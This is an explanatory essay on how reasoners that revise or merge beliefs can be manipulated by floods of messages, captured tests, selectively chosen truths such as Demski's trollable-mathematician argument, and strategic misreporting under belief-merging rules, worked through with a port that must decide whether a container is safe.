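An AGM port accepts the latest message it receives. In *Dynamics of Beliefs*, Konieczny reports that James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang object to this approach. They argue that if the messages all describe an unchanging world, the latest one deserves no special treatment. They propose weighting each message by its reliability and combining all the messages at once. A message then prevails over any number of contradicting messages with lower weights, so a thousand anonymous denials cannot overturn one trusted record. This protects the port from floods of messages only if the manipulator cannot obtain a high weight.

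In minimally inconsistent LP, a dispute over r makes r a glut (both true and false) and blocks the inference to s. Golan's *Simple Sequent System for Minimally Inconsistent LP* quotes Priest's idea of treating a situation as "no more inconsistent than we are forced to assume". Anyone who can send the port messages helps determine what it is forced to assume. By sending two messages for each basic sentence, a manipulator can make the port answer "yes and no" to every question.

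Cautious inference also loses s, but it can still reason by cases. Suppose the port has a second rule, "if the container did not arrive on Tuesday, storage fees start on Friday". Every maximal consistent subset contains both rules and either r or ¬r, so a cautious port concludes that fees start on Friday whichever date is right. A port using minimally inconsistent LP cannot draw this conclusion, because when r is a glut, both rules hold even if s is false. Cautious inference takes more computation, because each unrelated dispute doubles the number of maximal consistent subsets.

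For the evidence-seeking port, testing twenty false alarms costs 100, as much as releasing one unsafe container. Enough false alarms can also make testing no longer worthwhile. Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary alarms are genuine, and a manipulator adds three false alarms for each ordinary one, so that only 7.5 per cent of all alarms are genuine. Releasing a container after an alarm then costs 7.5 on average, while testing it costs 7.6. The port does slightly better to stop testing and release every container, including all those with genuine leaks. Whether it tests or not, its average loss for each ordinary alarm rises from 9.4 to about 30.

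The port could ask callers for a deposit, which they would lose if the test finds nothing. That would make floods expensive, but it would also deter honest callers, some of whom would lose their money because the test misses one unsafe container in ten.

### A captured check

If the test always reports "safe", the evidence-seeking port pays 5 and then releases every container it tests. With a 30 per cent chance of danger, the average cost is 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35. If the port had not tested, it would have held the container at an average cost of 14. A manipulator who wants delay can instead make the test always report "unsafe", which costs the port an average of 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19.

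The port does not need complete confidence in the test. If c is the chance that somebody has captured it, the average cost of testing and following the result is

9.4 × (1 − c) + 35 × c

This is below 14 if c is less than about 18 per cent. The formula assumes that a captured test always reports "safe" and that tests of safe and unsafe containers are equally likely to be captured.

A second tester can limit the damage. Suppose the port buys a test from the second tester whenever the first reports "safe", and releases the container only if both report "safe". The second tester charges the same price, makes mistakes just as often but independently of the first, and is certainly honest.

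| Policy | Average cost if the first test is honest | Average cost if it always reports "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold without testing | 14 | 14 |
| One test | 9.4 | 35 |
| Two tests | 11.3 | 14.4 |

A second test was not worth doing when the port could rely on the first, but it becomes worthwhile as insurance once the chance of capture exceeds about 8 per cent.

A second test does not protect the port if it shares a weakness with the first. The two inspectors may use the same faulty gauge, work for the same company, or copy from the same record. If the manipulator controls both, the port pays 10 for tests and still releases everything, at an average cost of 40. Adding testers helps only to the extent that controlling one does not make it easier to control the next. The port can also pick the inspector at random after the alarm arrives, so that a manipulator who has bribed one inspector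 in ten has only a 10 per cent chance of controlling the test.

The port also needs a rule for tests that disagree. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) develops a theory in which a reasoner forms beliefs about its sources' expertise, such as "at least one of these two is an expert on leaks". The theory covers conflicts caused by a lack of expertise, not those caused by bribing an expert. If the port has no information about the tests' reliability, *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (2022) recommends accepting only what holds however reliable each source might be, which leads back to maximal consistent subsets. A captured test can then cancel the result of an uncaptured one, but it cannot establish a falsehood by itself.

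Cautious inference and minimally inconsistent LP already behave this way in the table. Neither port will treat the container as simply safe after a test, whether the test is captured or honest, because the old message ¬q stays in the store. A filter can also be captured. Whoever controls the list of credible sentences can remove ¬q from it, and the port will then ignore every warning and release the container.

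### True but selective evidence

In the last column of the table, the port loses a true belief even though the manipulator tells the truth, so a filter designed to catch lies doesn't detect the attack. The effect is larger when the port works with probabilities and the manipulator can choose from many true statements.

Suppose the port thinks the container is 70 per cent likely to be safe. A caller says, "Either the container is unsafe, or the first ball in yesterday's lottery was even." This is true because the ball was even. The port doesn't know the result and considers odd and even equally likely, so the statement rules out half of the cases in which the container is safe and none of the cases in which it is unsafe. The odds that it is safe fall from 7:3 to 7:6. A similar statement about the second ball lowers them to 7:12, which makes the container 63 per cent likely to be unsafe. The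 evidence-seeking port should not buy a test when this probability is above about 46 per cent, so it holds a safe container without looking inside. After ten such statements, the port thinks the container is only 0.2 per cent likely to be safe.

The port can recover by looking up the lottery results, after which the ten statements carry no information about the container. Abram Demski's argument in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* concerns a case where the supply of such statements never runs out. A mathematician holds probabilities about sentences of arithmetic, and somebody shows them theorems one at a time. Every theorem is true, but the other person chooses which ones to show. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the mathematician:

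- A program can compute their probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem has probability zero.
- They update by Bayes' theorem on each theorem they see, without considering why somebody chose it.

Let x be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The manipulator lowers it as follows:

1. Find a theorem t that the mathematician considers at most 50 per cent likely if x is true. One always exists. Otherwise every theorem would be more than 50 per cent likely given x, and every refutable sentence less than 50 per cent likely, so a program could use these probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences. Logicians have proved that no program can do that.
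2. Show the mathematician "if x then t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. The new theorem rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x. It rules out no case where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
4. Repeat with another theorem.

Applying the same method to ¬x raises the probability of x. The manipulator can drive this probability up and down without limit until somebody proves or refutes x. Demski's real example of lowering a probability is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which may make people doubt the axiom of choice by showing that it lets one cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.

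Demski was less worried about manipulators than about mathematicians who mislead themselves through the order in which they look for proofs. He hoped a manipulator might need more computing power than the target, but a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, suggests manipulation is fairly easy. A weaker manipulator can use theorems that shift the odds by less than half.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how Sam Eisenstat got around the result by changing the fourth assumption. His method uses a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance of selection. The mathematician reasons as if nature draws sentences from μ one at a time, skips any that contradict those already announced, and announces the rest. When the mathematician sees φ as the fifth theorem, they update on "the fifth announcement was φ" and not merely on "φ is true".

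While φ is undecided, it could be the next sentence announced, so its probability is always at least μ(φ). ¬φ could also be next, so the probability of φ is always at most 1 − μ(¬φ). Eisenstat also showed that the probabilities converge, and that their limits depend only on which sentences are announced, not their order.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out in a comment that the values of μ cannot add up to more than 1. Fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a value above 1 per cent. For almost all the others, a manipulator can still move the probability from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. The method also offers no protection against lies, because Eisenstat's mathematician gives every announcement probability 1.

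Both results suggest that a reasoner should consider why someone is telling it a particular truth. A port that knew the caller was choosing lottery facts to make the container look dangerous would have no reason to change its estimate. Demski discusses this defence but had not found a good way to model it.

### Several sources with aims of their own

A port may collect reports from several sources at once and combine them into one set of beliefs, which logicians call belief merging. Konieczny recommends this when the port has no reason to consider the new message more reliable than its old beliefs. Each source may then consider misreporting to get a result it prefers. A merging method is strategy-proof if no source can gain by misreporting, even if it knows the method and every other source's report.

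*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) illustrates the problem with three friends planning a holiday. The same methods merge beliefs and goals, and in this example each friend reports a list of acceptable plans. The distance from a plan to a friend's list is the number of yes-or-no choices (long trip, seaside, mountains) that must change to reach the nearest plan on the list. The group adds up each plan's three distances and accepts the plans with the lowest total.

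Marie would accept a short stay at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the seaside and the mountains. If she hides that she would accept the long trip, the totals change.

| Plan | Alain's distance | Pierre's distance | Marie's, if honest | Total | Marie's, if not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
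| Long, seaside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Long, both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The other four plans have totals of at least 3 either way. If Marie is honest, three plans tie, including the long seaside trip, which she does not want. If she hides an option she would have accepted, the seaside trip drops out of the tie and only plans she likes remain.

Whether a source gains depends on how its satisfaction is measured. Everaere and colleagues consider three measures: whether the merged result is compatible with the source's position, whether the result implies that position, and what share of the possibilities the result leaves open fits that position. The table shows which methods are strategy-proof in general.

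| Merging method | Compatible | Implied | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the worlds that fit the most sources | yes | yes | yes |
| Add up Dalal's distances, as in the example | no | no | no |
| Choose the worlds whose largest distance is smallest, then compare the next largest | no | no | no |
| Cautious inference from the sources' pooled sentences | yes | yes | no |
| The same, using only the subsets with the most sentences | no | no | no |

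The first method resembles approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Some of the other methods become strategy-proof under restrictions. For example, adding up Dalal's distances is strategy-proof on all three measures if the potential liar takes a position on every basic sentence. But when a source also counts a near miss as partial success, the researchers find that no method in the table is strategy-proof.

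The researchers chose these measures themselves. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) criticises other studies for imposing a measure of closeness from outside, and instead models a particular decision and what people want from it.

Strategy-proofness is also a limited guarantee. Cautious inference passes two of the three tests even though one false message can dislodge any belief, because the tests cover only sources that want the result to match their own position, not a competitor who wants to cause confusion. If a smuggler wants the port to believe that the container is safe, strategy-proofness means that no other report works better than "it is safe", but that report may still succeed. The theorems also assume that each source reports once. Under the first method in the table, a manipulator who reports under ten names can outvote nine honest inspectors.

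Most of the protection disappears if the port has to turn the merged result into separate yes-or-no decisions. *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs* (Haret and Wallner, 2019) shows that nearly all the main distance-based methods are then open to manipulation, including the one that resembles approval voting. In one example, four people decide which of three candidates should receive an award, and a candidate wins only if every merged possibility includes them. One person wants only candidate A to win. B alone wins if he reports this honestly, but A and C win if he pretends to want both of them. Deciding whether a lie that marks every basic sentence true or false can remove a particular winner is Σp2-complete, but small cases are as easy here as in the announcement problem, since with three candidates the manipulator has only eight combinations to compare.
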